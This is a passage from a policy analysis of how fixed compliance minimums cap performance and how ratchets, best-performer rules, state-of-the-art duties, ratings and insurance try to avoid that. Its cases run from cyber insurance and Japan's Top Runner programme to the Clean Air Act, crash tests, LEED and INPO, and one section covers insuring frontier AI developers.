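| 88% and 4% | 88 | 396 | 18% |

At the first setting, 11 of every 12 flagged firms have no breach during the year. If only 10 of the 10,000 firms were going to be breached, fewer than 1% of flagged firms would be. A regulator that fined every flagged firm would therefore mostly punish firms that had no breach.

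The same forecast is very useful to an insurer setting prices. In the first row, unflagged firms have a 0.11% chance of a breach, so a flagged firm is about 74 times as likely to have one. An insurer that charged all 10,000 firms the same price would lose the safer firms to a rival that scanned them and offered a discount.

The model would probably work less well for an insurer. The comparison organisations were a random sample from nearly three million owners of internet addresses, so many may have been small networks that nobody would attack or report on. Some victims' websites ran on a hosting company's computers, and for those the researchers measured the whole hosting company. The model may therefore have partly learned to recognise large, busy networks, although size alone predicted worse than all the measurements together. An insurer, though, needs to distinguish between similar applicants.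 Most of the incidents were attacks on websites, and the researchers left out stolen equipment and deliberate misuse by insiders, which caused many of the hospital breaches.

Liu and colleagues also looked at five large breaches of 2014. With a cut-off score of 0.85, their method would have flagged four of the victims and missed Target, which scored 0.84. Target's intruders came in through a contractor, but the researchers suggest that weak supervision of suppliers can accompany other faults that are visible from outside.

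### Which controls go with fewer claims

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Marsh McLennan had clients' answers about their internal controls. It compared those answers with cyber claims and other reported incidents in the United States from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it, so a figure of 2 means that companies without the control had twice the rate. The study is commercial, and Marsh McLennan sells insurance and risk advice to the kind of company it studied.

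| Control | Ratio of incident rates | Companies with the control |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
| Tools that manage administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

Multi-factor authentication did poorly unless companies used it widely. The ratio was 0.85 for companies that required it for administrators, which suggests no benefit, and 1.44 for those that required it for remote access, administrators and critical data together. A company in ICS's position, with it on the firewall but not the server, could tick "yes" and get little protection.

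The 5.58 ratio looks less reliable because 96% of companies had the control, according to the same row. In a sample of 1,000 companies, only 40 would lack it. If 2% of the other 960 had an incident, the ratio would depend on four or five incidents among the 40, and two fewer would lower it to about 3. Marsh McLennan also analyzed each control separately, so some of the ratio must reflect other things those companies were failing to do.

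The two rows on fixing flaws are more relevant to compliance ceilings. A seven-day target for fixing lesser flaws went with a larger difference in incidents than a target for critical flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. The few companies that hurry to fix even lesser flaws are probably careful about everything. If so, doing more than most insurers demand is a sign of a safer company, and a form that records only whether an applicant meets the minimum does not capture it.

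Marsh McLennan's Cyber Risk Analytics Center also tested Bitsight's ratings, using incidents from 2018 to 2021 and ratings data on 365,000 organisations. The overall rating and 13 of its components were correlated with incidents. The component that measures how quickly an organisation fixes important flaws had the strongest correlation. Bitsight describes the correlations as statistically significant in its summary but doesn't give their sizes, and in a very large sample even a correlation too small to affect an insurer's prices can be statistically significant.

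### Tidying what the scanner sees

Bitsight advises companies to use good results on these measures to negotiate better cover. This gives companies a reason to improve whatever the scanner measures, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that unmeasured work will get less effort if the same people do both kinds. Suppose a firm can spend $5,000 either on replacing website certificates, which would cut its premium by $8,000, or on testing its backups, which outside scans can't detect. A manager judged on this year's budget will replace the certificates.

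How much this matters depends on the measure. A firm that closes an exposed remote-access service to improve its score also shuts out some attackers. Certificate problems, by contrast, were the most informative of Liu and colleagues' five signs of poor management, but the researchers explain that these signs are symptoms of an organisation neglecting its systems, not necessarily direct weaknesses. If firms fix their certificates because insurers score them, the score improves while the neglect continues, and the forecast becomes less accurate.

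Some symptoms are harder to fake. In the same model, how long a network's bad periods lasted and how often they returned counted for about twice as much as the amount of malicious activity. To do well on those measures, a firm has to keep cleaning up infected computers promptly, which is useful work. Liu and colleagues found that feeding the model false incident labels did little damage, but they didn't test what happens if firms tidy their networks for the scanner.

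None of these studies followed firms after they learned their scores, so they cannot show whether firms neglected defenses a scanner cannot see. An insurer could find out by sending scan results to a random half of its customers and later testing backups and internal access controls in both groups. If these defenses got worse only among customers who had seen their results, the score would be displacing better practice.

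### FedRAMP 20x

A buyer with enough power can also ask for evidence from inside a supplier's systems. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has traditionally relied on long written descriptions of a provider's controls and periodic checks by outside assessors. In March 2025 the government announced FedRAMP 20x to try to replace much of that paperwork with machine-readable evidence organised around a set of security indicators. For instance, a provider could have software list every administrator account each day and report any without multi-factor authentication, instead of writing a paragraph about its policy on those accounts.

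Frequent automatic checks would make it harder for providers to lapse between audits, and could cover internal systems that outside scans cannot reach. But the provider still runs the software, so an assessor has to confirm that it covers every system that matters, as with the encryption tool in KPMG's example. Machine-readable evidence does not remove a ceiling by itself. Agencies would have to see, for example, how many days a provider takes to fix flaws, not just that it met the deadline.

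### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurers with better data may not use it to improve security. Talesh and Cunningham (2021), in *The Technologization of Insurance*, interviewed people across the cyber insurance field and concluded that insurers' new data tools had a largely symbolic effect on customers' security. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, argued that market forces limit what insurers can achieve. An insurer that demands an expensive control may lose the customer to a less demanding competitor.

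Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes the wider dispute over whether insurers work well as private regulators. Supporters cite insurers that enforced safety codes, audited customers and paid for safety research. Critics cite insurers that underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged customers to avoid liability through box-checking. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning a firm has less reason to be careful once someone else bears the loss. Trout asks whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect, compared with having no insurance.

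### Insuring frontier AI developers

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies this test to the developers of the most advanced AI systems. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers, because customers do little to punish firms in advance for taking such risks and founders tend to be overconfident about them.

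The size of the possible losses is a serious obstacle. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $250 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so it would save an average of only $25 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion would save $5 million a year, so it could not offer a discount close to the safeguard's cost. The policy would have to cover $400 billion before lower expected claims alone paid for the safeguard.

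An insurer could still correct a developer's optimism. If the developer believed the chance was 0.01%, it would value the safeguard at only $2.5 million, while the insurer would value it at $5 million despite covering only a fifth of the exposure. The insurer's $5 million might be enough to get cheap precautions adopted, but not this safeguard.

Insurers would also have very little data to learn from. A cyber insurer with thousands of customers sees claims every year. If five developers each had a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, there would be a 61% chance of none in ten years. If the true risk were 3%, there would still be a 22% chance of none. Insurers could therefore learn little from a decade without losses about whether premiums were three times too low, and even less about which developer was safest.

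Trout does not expect the ordinary market to solve this. He proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, and that the requirement be designed to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, and an accident at one could damage the reputation of all, so each would have some reason to want the others inspected. The largest disasters might still cost more than all the members' assets combined.

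A specialised insurer would have to judge developers by their practices until it had losses to study. If it charged every developer that met a list of safeguards the same premium, it would repeat the mistake insurers made with questionnaires. It could instead send its own engineers to inspect each developer and set the premium according to their findings, much as the nuclear industry has linked insurance to safety ratings. Those engineers would need to recognise good practice in a field that has had few catastrophes, if any, from which to learn which safeguards work.

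## Standards that move: ratchets, best-performer rules and state-of-the-art duties

A fixed minimum gives leading organisations no reason to improve once they have passed it, and it becomes outdated as practice improves. Some laws try to avoid both problems by tying the requirement to what the leaders already do. Such a law can work as a ratchet, a rule that raises a standard on a schedule or as the best performers improve, and does not let it fall. But if a leader's improvement becomes the next requirement for everyone, including the leader, the leader may prefer to keep it off the market.

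### Japan's Top Runner programme

Since 1998 Japan has based energy-efficiency targets for cars, appliances and other products on the most efficient model on sale. According to the government's brochure, *Top Runner Program* (2015), a working group measures every product on the market in a category with industry's help. It sets the target at the best result plus the improvement it expects from new technology, with a deadline three to ten years ahead. By then, each manufacturer's average in that category, weighted by units shipped, has to reach the target.

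Averaging rewards manufacturers for beating the target. Suppose the target for a type of television is 100 kilowatt-hours a year. An ordinary minimum would ban a popular model that uses 130 and give no credit for a model that uses 80. Under Top Runner, a manufacturer can sell 40,000 of the 130 model if it also sells 60,000 of the 80 model, because its average is then 100.

When the working group looks for the best product, it ignores some, including custom-made goods, products that a company sells at a loss to improve its image, and technologies with a tiny market share and an uncertain future. Otherwise one exotic model could set a target that no other manufacturer could reach.

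Kim (2025), in *Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan*, compares the improvement in several categories with the government's forecast.

| Product | Period | Forecast improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Passenger cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Gas cookers | 2002–2008 | 20.3% | 25.8% |
| Rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
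| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Routers | 2006–2010 | 16.3% | 40.9% |
| Televisions | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |

The figure for cars measures distance per litre, so an improvement of 48.8% means a car uses about a third less fuel per kilometre. The brochure claims that every category beat its forecast, but its table shows that three fell short, including small air conditioners. Across 13 product groups, bigEE reports an expected improvement of 35% and an actual improvement of 48%.

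These results do not show how much the programme achieved, because there is no comparison group. Television makers were replacing cathode-ray tubes with flat panels in those years and would have cut electricity use anyway. Beating a forecast can also mean the forecast was too low. According to *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, manufacturers help set the targets and have always met them, so the government has never had to take enforcement action.

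A target based on the best product can still become outdated quickly, as happened with televisions. The government's Energy Efficiency Standards Subcommittee found that by December 2008, 98.2% of the models on sale already met the target for that fiscal year. The subcommittee took this as a sign that the standards were working and brought the next review forward. But a target that almost every model meets no longer puts much pressure on laggards.

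### Why a manufacturer might hold back its best model

In economics, the ratchet effect is the temptation to underperform now in order to face an easier target later. Firms in Maxwell's model have a similar reason not to innovate.

Suppose the best television on sale uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year, and one manufacturer has a model ready that uses 80. The government will set the next target in ten months. Launching now would earn the company an extra $3 million before then, but the resulting tighter target would later cost it $5 million in improvements to its cheaper models, so it would do better to wait. But if the tighter target also hurt its rivals enough to shift $4 million in sales to the company, it would do better to launch now and come out $2 million ahead.

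Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, tested which motive was stronger among Japanese television makers, using sales data on 854 models from April 2008 to March 2012. The government settled the new targets around February 2009, and they took effect in April 2012. The efficiency of the best newly released models jumped at about the time of the government's decision, so manufacturers may have been waiting for it.

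The jump appeared among full-high-definition televisions but not among the others. Amano and Ohashi extended Ronnen's two-firm model to two periods and found that firms with similar costs have more reason to hold back, because a tighter target would not give any of them much advantage. Full-HD makers probably had similar costs, since only three suppliers made 32-inch full-HD panels in early 2006, compared with seven for the older kind.

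Timing alone cannot prove the motive, since a new component could have reached full-HD sets that same winter. Amano and Ohashi estimated each manufacturer's costs and simulated what it would have launched under different rules. Manufacturers commonly held back in these simulations, and Amano and Ohashi found no incentive for them to push the target up. An earlier version of the paper, Amano (2016), concluded that manufacturers with a cost advantage might push targets up. The simulations also assume that each manufacturer expected the final target to match the best model then on sale, which ignores how rivals might respond to a launch.

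Few studies have measured the effect elsewhere, and Isogawa and Ohashi (2019) call such research scarce in *Price Effects of Target Ratcheting*, a progress report on Japanese medical devices. Amano and Ohashi also mention American carmakers, who said in 1970 that they could not meet new emission limits. Two months after the government agreed to extend the deadlines, a major manufacturer announced technology that could meet them.

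By the definition used here, a television held back for this reason is evidence of a compliance ceiling, because its maker would have sold it sooner without the rule. But the delay was probably short, and manufacturers later went beyond the target. In Amano and Ohashi's data, the average television launched in 2011 had an efficiency score of 140, where 100 meets the target. Shop labels showed each television's running costs and score, so buyers could see how far it exceeded the requirement. This gave manufacturers a reason to keep improving, unlike the pass/fail certificate modelled earlier.

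### The cleanest 12% of plants

The US Clean Air Act ties its requirements for toxic air pollution to a group of best performers instead of a single one. Before 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had wide discretion over these pollutants and set standards for only seven in two decades, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). Congress then listed more than 100 pollutants and told the agency how to calculate the least strict standard it could set, known as the floor.

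For existing plants, the floor is the average emission level of the best-performing 12%. For new plants, it is the level of the best-controlled similar plant, as Friedland (2002) explains in *The DC Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor*. The agency then considers whether plants could achieve a stricter "beyond-the-floor" standard, given factors such as cost.

In a hypothetical industry of 50 kilns that emit mercury, the best 12% are six kilns. They emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams per tonne of product, so the floor is their average, 4 grams per tonne.

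| Kilns, from cleanest to dirtiest | Grams per tonne | What the floor requires |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| 5 | 5 | A cut of 20% |
| 6 | 7 | A cut of 43% |
| 7 to 50 | 8 to 40 | Cuts of 50% to 90% |

Under the floor, 46 of the 50 kilns must improve, including two of the six best. The floor is far stricter than a minimum based on what most kilns already do. But the cleanest kiln could double its emissions and still comply, so the rule alone does not stop the very best kilns from polluting more. A new kiln would have to match the cleanest one, at 2 grams.

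Averaging also weakens the ratchet effect. If kiln 4 installed a filter that cut its emissions from 4 grams to 1 before the agency collected its data, the floor would fall only from 4 grams to 3.5. A company that owned only that kiln would have no reason to hide the improvement, and might benefit because its rivals would have to pay to meet the tighter limit. A company that also owned ten of the dirtiest kilns would have to bring all of them down to 3.5 grams, so it might delay installing the filter until after the agency had collected its data.

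The rule works poorly in small industries. According to EPA (2015), the agency averages the best five plants when an industry has fewer than 30. If there are only five plants, that average includes the worst one. For example, if the five emitted 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 grams, the dirtiest plant would weaken the standard by raising the floor to 10 grams, which the other four would already meet.

A regulator can also weaken the rule through its choice of method. Cetient's *Sierra Club v. EPA* describes how the EPA set a standard for hazardous-waste burners. The agency found the best-performing 12% of plants, identified the control technology used by the median plant among them, and set the floor at the emissions of the worst-performing plant with that technology. If the median plant in the example used a fabric filter, and a badly maintained kiln with the same filter emitted 15 grams, this method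 would produce a floor of 15 grams instead of 4. A federal appeals court rejected the method in 2001, and in 2007 it struck down standards for brick kilns that relied on similar reasoning.

The 12% rule is only partly a ratchet. The Act requires the agency to review each standard at least every eight years, but the standard does not tighten automatically between reviews when the best performers become cleaner.

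### Best available techniques in the EU

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires large plants, such as power stations and steelworks, to use best available techniques. It defines these as the "most effective and advanced stage" of methods practically suitable as a basis for emission limits (revised text in EUR-Lex, 2024). For each industry, the European Commission publishes conclusions that describe the techniques and give the range of emission levels achieved by plants using them. National or local authorities then write each plant's permit.

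Before the 2024 revision, authorities had to set limits that kept emissions from exceeding the range. The European Commission's *Establishing best available techniques (BAT) conclusions* (2021) describes this requirement for large combustion plants. If the range for a pollutant ran from 20 to 80 milligrams per cubic metre, a limit of 80 satisfied the law. An authority that chose 40 would have had to defend that limit against the plant's lawyers without a legal duty to be that strict.

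Many authorities therefore chose the lax end, which was one reason for the revision. The Commission considered making the strict end the starting point for every permit. The revised directive requires authorities to set the strictest limits the plant can achieve with the best available techniques, and the operator to assess whether it could meet the strict end of the range. In the example, a plant that could achieve 40 should now get a limit of about 40 instead of 80.

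The clustering of permits shows that authorities turned a range based on good practice into an ordinary minimum. It does not show that plants polluted up to their limits, since a careful operator might emit 30 milligrams under a limit of 80 to leave room for bad days. Only measurements could show whether emissions from cleaner plants then rose.

The revision also gives plants a new reason to understate what they can achieve. An operator that admits it can reach 25 milligrams may have to do so every year, but it keeps more freedom if it can persuade the authority that 60 is its best. The authority would need its own engineers, or data from similar plants, to challenge that claim. EU countries had until July 2026 to write the changes into national law, so it is too early to tell whether permits have become stricter.

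### The German scale and the Kalkar decision

A state-of-the-art duty is a legal duty to match the most advanced proven practice, rather than a fixed list of controls or a number calculated from the leaders' results. German law places it between a weaker duty and a stronger one. *Standardization and the state of the art*, published by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, traces this three-step scale to a Federal Constitutional Court decision of 8 August 1978.

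In an imaginary industry, most companies secure remote logins with a code sent by text message, a few have used physical security keys for years without trouble, and a university has demonstrated something better in the laboratory.

| Legal duty | What it demands | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Methods that practitioners have tested and most of them accept | Codes by text message |
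| State of the art | The most advanced methods that have proved themselves in practice, even if most firms don't use them | Security keys |
| State of science and technology | Whatever precautions the latest science says are necessary | Possibly the laboratory method |

At the first step, the law can never get ahead of the majority. At the second, a few successful companies can change everyone else's obligations without a new law. At the third, the law can require a precaution that nobody can yet provide. If scientific knowledge shows that such a precaution is necessary, the authority must refuse the licence.

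The 1978 case concerned a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". According to Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*, a farm owner challenged the licence because the plant was a fast breeder, a newer type of reactor. One question was whether the Act's open wording left too much for officials to decide.

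The court upheld the law and treated its vagueness as part of what protected people. It reasoned that rigid rules would probably hold back both technical progress and the protection of people's rights, because the legislature could not keep rewriting them as knowledge advanced. It also held that new developments may oblige the legislature to re-examine its original decision, according to a translation from the University of Texas School of Law.

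### Data protection and network security

EU law uses weaker versions of this duty for computer security. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk, "taking into account the state of the art" and the cost of implementation. The NIS2 Directive, which covers network security in sectors such as energy, transport and health, has similar wording but also mentions relevant European and international standards. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models also refers to the state of the art.

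A duty to take the state of the art into account is looser than a duty to match it. A small clinic could argue that security keys for all its staff cost too much for the risk they remove, and a regulator might agree. A large hospital group would find that argument harder to make. The requirement therefore rises with the organisation's resources and the risk, unlike a single list that applies to everyone.

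The main objection to state-of-the-art duties is that organisations cannot tell in advance what the law requires. A security manager asking for money needs to know whether text-message codes are still acceptable, but may not find out until a regulator investigates a breach. This uncertainty can push cautious organisations to do more than necessary, as it may have done in nursing homes before states published a staffing number. It can also let careless organisations claim that whatever they do is the state of the art.

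Regulators can address much of this with guidance that they update more often than the law. In October 2024, for example, the Commission issued detailed security requirements under NIS2 for cloud providers, data centres and certain other digital companies. But detailed requirements can become a new checklist. To keep them from becoming a ceiling, a regulator has to revise them regularly and make clear that companies facing unusually high risks must go further.

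### Negligence and the tugs without radios

Courts can also require more of a company than industry custom or regulations do. The classic American case began when two coal barges sank in a storm off the New Jersey coast in 1928. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held that the tugs were nevertheless unseaworthy. The court accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." The court's standard therefore went beyond the first step of the German scale.

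American negligence law generally treats statutes similarly. Breaking a safety statute can be strong evidence of negligence, but obeying one does not by itself disprove it, because a reasonable person might have taken further precautions. A jury can find a company liable even though it met every statutory requirement. Some statutes change this rule by blocking lawsuits against companies that comply.

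This possibility gives firms a reason to exceed a minimum standard, as long as injured people can find out what happened and afford to sue. Victims of data breaches often cannot show which company leaked their details or what the leak cost them, so the incentive is probably weaker in computer security than in shipping.

### Ohio's safe harbour

A safe harbour takes the opposite approach to *The T.J. Hooper* by protecting an organisation from some liability if it followed a named standard. The Ohio Data Protection Act, signed on 3 August 2018, was the first state law of this kind for data breaches, according to ZwillGen's *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018). By contrast, California's privacy act of the same year let people sue companies that failed to keep reasonable security.

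An Ohio company can raise an affirmative defence against tort claims, including negligence, if it has a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* explains that the programme must, among other aims, protect personal information against anticipated threats. The Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) lists frameworks that count towards the defence, including HIPAA for organisations it regulates and PCI DSS for companies that process cards. When one of the industry frameworks changes, a company has a year to catch up, so the standard for the defence changes too, but only as fast as the framework does.

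The pass/fail model shows why such a law could raise the quality of laggards but limit that of leaders. With the same costs and benefits as before, but no certificate, the leader would choose a quality of 0.4 and the laggard 0.1. The example then adds lawsuits with an expected cost of 0.3(1 − *q*), where *q* is the firm's quality, and a safe harbour that removes this cost for any firm whose quality is at least 0.6.

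| | Leader's quality | Laggard's quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every firm can be sued | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Safe harbour at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The laggard improves by half to avoid lawsuits. The leader was above 0.6 partly because each improvement reduced its legal risk, so once it has immunity, it drops back to that level.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* made the second half of this argument in 2018, warning of a race to the bottom. The group also objected that victims would lose compensation, which would harm them even if security improved.

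Ohio's protection may be too weak to have either effect. In *Ohio Law Offers Safe Harbor to Companies Meeting Cyber Standards* (Mondaq, 2019), a law firm compares it to a small umbrella in a downpour and doubts that any company will ever be able to use it. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract. After a data breach that suggests it did not conform, the company also has to prove that it did. Heartland and Target faced much the same difficulty with PCI DSS, although Ohio's "reasonably conforms" test is easier to meet than a requirement to have every control in place.

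Other states have copied the idea with changes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes these statutes as still at an early stage. Connecticut's 2021 law and a Texas law that took effect in September 2025 protect companies only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. Companies in those states must still compensate their victims, so they have more reason to exceed the framework than they would with full immunity.

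Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these laws changed companies' security. Because the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees, researchers could test its effect by scanning companies just below and just above that size from the internet, before and after September 2025. They should analyse the companies that started with the strongest defences separately from those that started with the weakest.

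## Ratings and tiers above the minimum

Publishing grades above an unchanged minimum is another way to keep leaders improving. In the pass/fail model, the leader stopped at a quality of 0.6 because buyers could not see any quality above that. The table adds certificates to that model. The original certificate, at 0.6, earns a premium of 0.14. A gold certificate at 0.9 earns 0.15 more than that, and a bronze one at 0.3 earns 0.05.

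| Certificates on offer | Leader's quality | Laggard's quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original only | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Original and gold | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Original, gold and bronze | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 has a net cost of 0.105 for the leader and 0.195 for the laggard, so only the leader seeks gold. Its quality is still below the 1.0 it chose when buyers could see quality directly. Adding a bronze tier lowers the laggard's quality, because the laggard nets 0.03 at bronze (0.05 less a cost of 0.02) but only 0.015 at the original certificate (0.14 less 0.125).

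### Why certifiers hide failed attempts

The premiums would not stay fixed in practice, because a second-rank certificate makes buyers wonder whether the firm tried for the first rank and failed. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models this suspicion. Sellers don't know at first how good their product is. A demanding certifier passes only high-quality products, while a lenient one passes any acceptable product. Sellers can go to the lenient certifier after the demanding one rejects them.

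Suppose half of all acceptable products are high quality. Buyers pay 100 for a product they know is high quality, 40 for one they know is low quality, and 70 if they can't tell. Going to a second certifier causes a delay that costs the seller 10% of the price.

If every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier, they all get 70. But a seller who tries the demanding certifier first gets 100 half the time, and still gets 63 after failing if buyers don't know about the failure. That averages 81.5, so every seller tries the demanding certifier first. Buyers then realise that only rejected products carry the lenient certificate and pay 40 for them, which is worth 36 after the delay. Sellers now average 68, less than the 70 they would get if none of them had tried.

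If rejections were published, a seller who failed to get the demanding certificate would get 36 even if nobody else had tried, so all sellers would go straight to the lenient certifier and get 70. They would be better off, but buyers would no longer learn which products were high quality. Sellers would also lose their reason to improve, since good and mediocre products would earn the same. When Farhi and colleagues let sellers choose how much effort to make, quality was always higher if sellers tried for the demanding certificate first, and publishing rejections never raised it. If a government made companies disclose every failed attempt at a demanding security standard, fewer companies might therefore attempt it.

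With a single certifier that published exact grades, sellers would get an average of 70 without a delay, so they would prefer it to the demanding certifier if grading cost less than 2 extra. More generally, the model predicts detailed grades where grading is cheap and sellers are impatient and have little to lose from exposure.

The model assumes that certifiers measure accurately and report honestly, which many of the auditors in Gujarat did not. But it helps explain why some certifiers publish bad results. Farhi and colleagues find that when certifiers compete, rejections stay secret because sellers choose the certifier, not because they pay it. Colleges, by contrast, can insist on a particular entrance exam, and some of these exams have in the past disclosed a student's earlier attempts.

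### Crash tests and the passenger's side

Carmakers must meet legal safety requirements to sell a car, but this does not show buyers which car protects them best. Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, gives cars up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor in several tests. Carmakers cannot replace a tester that publishes a poor result with a more lenient one, and both programmes tighten their criteria over time.

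Rating programs have to make their tests harder over time, because a top grade that every car earns is only another pass mark. About one in five models earned a good rating when IIHS introduced its side-impact test in 2003, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. By the 2022 model year almost all models did, including all 20 small SUVs that IIHS then put through a harder version. Their results on the harder test varied widely, so buyers could again use side-impact ratings to compare them.

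In 2012 IIHS added a frontal test in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier, as when a front corner strikes a tree. No other organisation ran this "small overlap" test, so carmakers could meet the law without preparing for the test. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

IIHS had tested only the driver's side, since every car has a driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side. On the passenger's side, one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the car's door opened.

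Some of the smaller differences could be chance, and the structures that hold the pedals and steering wheel can brace the driver's side. But another test suggests that the large differences came from designing for the rating. IIHS also crashed the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V in an older test that uses 40% of the car's width, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the right-hand side, where their drivers sit, so a company selling the same model worldwide has to protect both sides in that kind of crash. The RAV4 protected its passenger badly in the other kind of crash, which nobody had been testing on that side.

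IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant quicker improvements. Because it compared the two sides of the same cars rather than older and newer models, the results show that passengers missed out on an improvement but don't show that their protection got worse.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. A good or acceptable result became a condition of its 2018 Top Safety Pick+ award, according to FenderBender (2018), a trade publication for repair shops. Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs in a later round of tests earned a good rating, one marginal and one poor. These were different models from the seven tested in 2016, so the rise from one good rating to five does not measure how much any car improved. Such a rise would still be expected if carmakers had responded to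 the new test.

### Four stopping points for green buildings

LEED, the US Green Building Council's certificate, has four tiers: certified, silver, gold and platinum. A building's tier depends on the total points it earns for features such as water efficiency and indoor air quality. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examined the scores of 5,238 new buildings under a version of LEED with 69 possible points.

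| Tier | Lowest score for the tier | Buildings one point short | Buildings at the lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certified | 26 | 1 | 243 |
| Silver | 33 | 66 | 494 |
| Gold | 39 | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum | 52 | 1 | 65 |

About 46% of the buildings had the lowest or second-lowest score in their tier. A builder aiming only for the tier's minimum may still end up with the second-lowest score, because the Council initially rejects many claimed points and project teams often claim more than they need.

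Most of the buildings (79%) finished above the lowest tier, which suggests that tiers gave builders a reason to exceed the minimum, though they might have done as much, or more, without tiers. To estimate the tiers' effect, Matisoff and colleagues left out the scores closest to each threshold, drew a smooth curve through the rest and compared it with the actual scores. They concluded that 15% to 20% of the buildings had earned more points than they would have without the thresholds.

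Their figures could also support a less favourable interpretation, that some builders stopped at a score of 39 or 40 when they would otherwise have gone further. About 900 fewer buildings scored from 41 to 51, in the upper part of gold, than the curve predicted. Only about 80 more than predicted had one of the two lowest platinum scores, so most of the missing buildings cannot have moved up to platinum. But the curve may also be too high in the middle of each tier, because the researchers scaled it up to account for the buildings they had left out. Scores cluster at several points, but we cannot tell from them how many builders did more to reach those points and how many did less.

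The points may also be a poor guide to how a building performs. In *Market Implications of Operational Performance Variability*, Gabe found that about a third of LEED buildings were probably misrepresented to the market, because their measured energy use differed from expectations. One likely reason is that the thresholds for energy credits are too close together for simulations to reliably tell apart. Many designs also earn just enough credits for their tier, so losing one would move them down.

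### Nuclear plants and their chief executives

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to push plants beyond what the law requires. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other utilities, examined each plant's operations, maintenance, training and safety culture about every two years. INPO then rated the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (substantially reduced safety margin).

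INPO gave the rating privately to the utility's chief executive. Plant evaluations stayed confidential, but chief executives could compare results at a conference where, according to Oil & Gas Journal, all plants received grades. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance was mandatory. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told the publication that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about some of its coal-fired ones.

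The utilities' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns collectively, could also read the evaluations at INPO's office and look for anything that affected whether it should insure a plant. Suspension from INPO would have limited a utility's ability to get insurance, though INPO had never needed to suspend one. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), insurers still use INPO's practices in deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

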